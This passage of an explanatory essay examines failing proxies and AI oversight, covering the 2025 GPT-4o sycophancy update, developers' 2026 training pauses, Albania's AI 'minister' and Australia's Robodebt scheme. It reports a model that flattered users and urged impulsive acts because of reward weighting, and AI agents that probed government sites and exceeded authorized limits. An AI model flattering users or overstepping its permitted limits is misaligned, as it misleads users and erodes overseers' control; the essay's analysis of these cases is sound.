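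The alternatives also made people's reported experiences slightly worse and had no detectable effect on wellbeing or knowledge of the news. All these effects are small. Engagement ranking looks like a proxy that has failed partially and mildly, but at enormous scale, and nobody has stopped it. Its power is limited because the algorithm chooses among posts people have written, and readers can close the app. A governing AI could also change schools, jobs and laws.

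### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

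An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. The flattering answer starts to win once the weight of approval passes 37.5%. Below that point, increasing the weight doesn't change which answer wins, so developers could make several harmless increases before one that causes the flattering answer to win.

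Most of OpenAI's checks missed the new model's sycophancy, which no test before release measured. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Experiments with simulated users had already produced similar behaviour.

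OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began the release on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI could act quickly because users noticed the fault at once, it alone controlled the model, and a working older version was available. A subtler fault might have lasted much longer. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If a model's advice felt helpful for months but did harm after a year, neither the ratings nor early complaints would reveal it.

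OpenAI has since promised to block a release based on expert doubts, even when the numbers look good. This rule is also sensible for anyone supervising a governing AI, but it only works if the supervisors are willing to overrule a measure that shows success.

### Restraint among competing developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Any remaining commitment to pause therefore applies only when Anthropic is well ahead, which is when a pause would harm the company least.

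But developers paused some training later in the year, after their AI agents had caused security incidents. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

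OpenAI went further in September, after more incidents, and paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

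Its rivals kept introducing new models. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, which is more specific than a general wish to slow down.

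Companies can evidently show restraint despite competition, since a leading company gave up weeks of training and a planned release while others moved ahead. Its motives may have been mixed, because releasing a model that exceeded its authority could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The companies also acted after incidents, whereas the pledge Anthropic dropped was meant to apply before any harm. Slow changes of the kind Christiano describes might never produce an incident clear enough to trigger a pause.

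These were also decisions by people about systems they could still switch off. They are evidence about whether people would correct an AI in time, but little evidence about whether an AI in charge would restrain itself.

### What governments have delegated so far

No government has publicly given an AI final authority over its budget, laws or armed forces. Albania came closest in name in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI assistant that was supposed to take over decisions about public contracts. But the decree made Rama responsible for Diella.

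Software has had more practical power over individual cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in the second half of the 2010s, used simple automated rules, not modern AI, to decide whether people had been overpaid welfare benefits. It shows what can happen when a government bases decisions on a proxy. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures, so the system divided these evenly across the year.

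Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and lived on benefits. Their earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, including the thirteen in which they earned nothing. The system would flag them as having hidden income and owing money. The average would have been exactly right for someone with a steady wage, but the system misjudged people with irregular work, who were also more likely to need benefits.

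Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. It lasted until a 2019 court case established that debts calculated by its method were unlawful, and the government later agreed to repay more than A$700 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. The situation was not extreme and the error was easy to explain, but correcting it took years, even with independent courts and a free press.

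### Which cases people record

We can't learn how often measures fail from a list of famous failures, because people seldom write about measures that work. Suppose governments use 1,000 measures, of which 50 fail and the rest work. If researchers write up 80% of the failures and 1% of the successes, they will describe 40 failures and about 10 successes. Someone who read all these accounts would conclude that four in five measures fail, when the true figure is one in twenty.

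John and colleagues also describe successes. In their account, drug companies spent a century finding ways around regulations, and governments kept revising them. Medicines still became far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure, and many consumer goods and workplaces became safer too. The measures were always imperfect, but somebody kept checking them against injuries and deaths, which are hard to fake.

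Preregistered experiments reduce this bias, because researchers commit to their questions before they see the results. Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant changes in three. If they had reported only those three, their alternative rankings would have seemed more powerful than they were. But researchers can run such experiments only on systems that already exist, and only at scales that people will tolerate.

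The record can also make measures look safer than they are. Robodebt's victims knew what they had earned and could prove the system wrong, but where nobody measures true value independently, a failing proxy looks like a success and goes unrecorded. Failures whose harm is still to come are also missing. Nobody can record a failure that leaves no survivors, so the absence of such failures from history is only weak evidence about how likely one would be under a much more powerful system.
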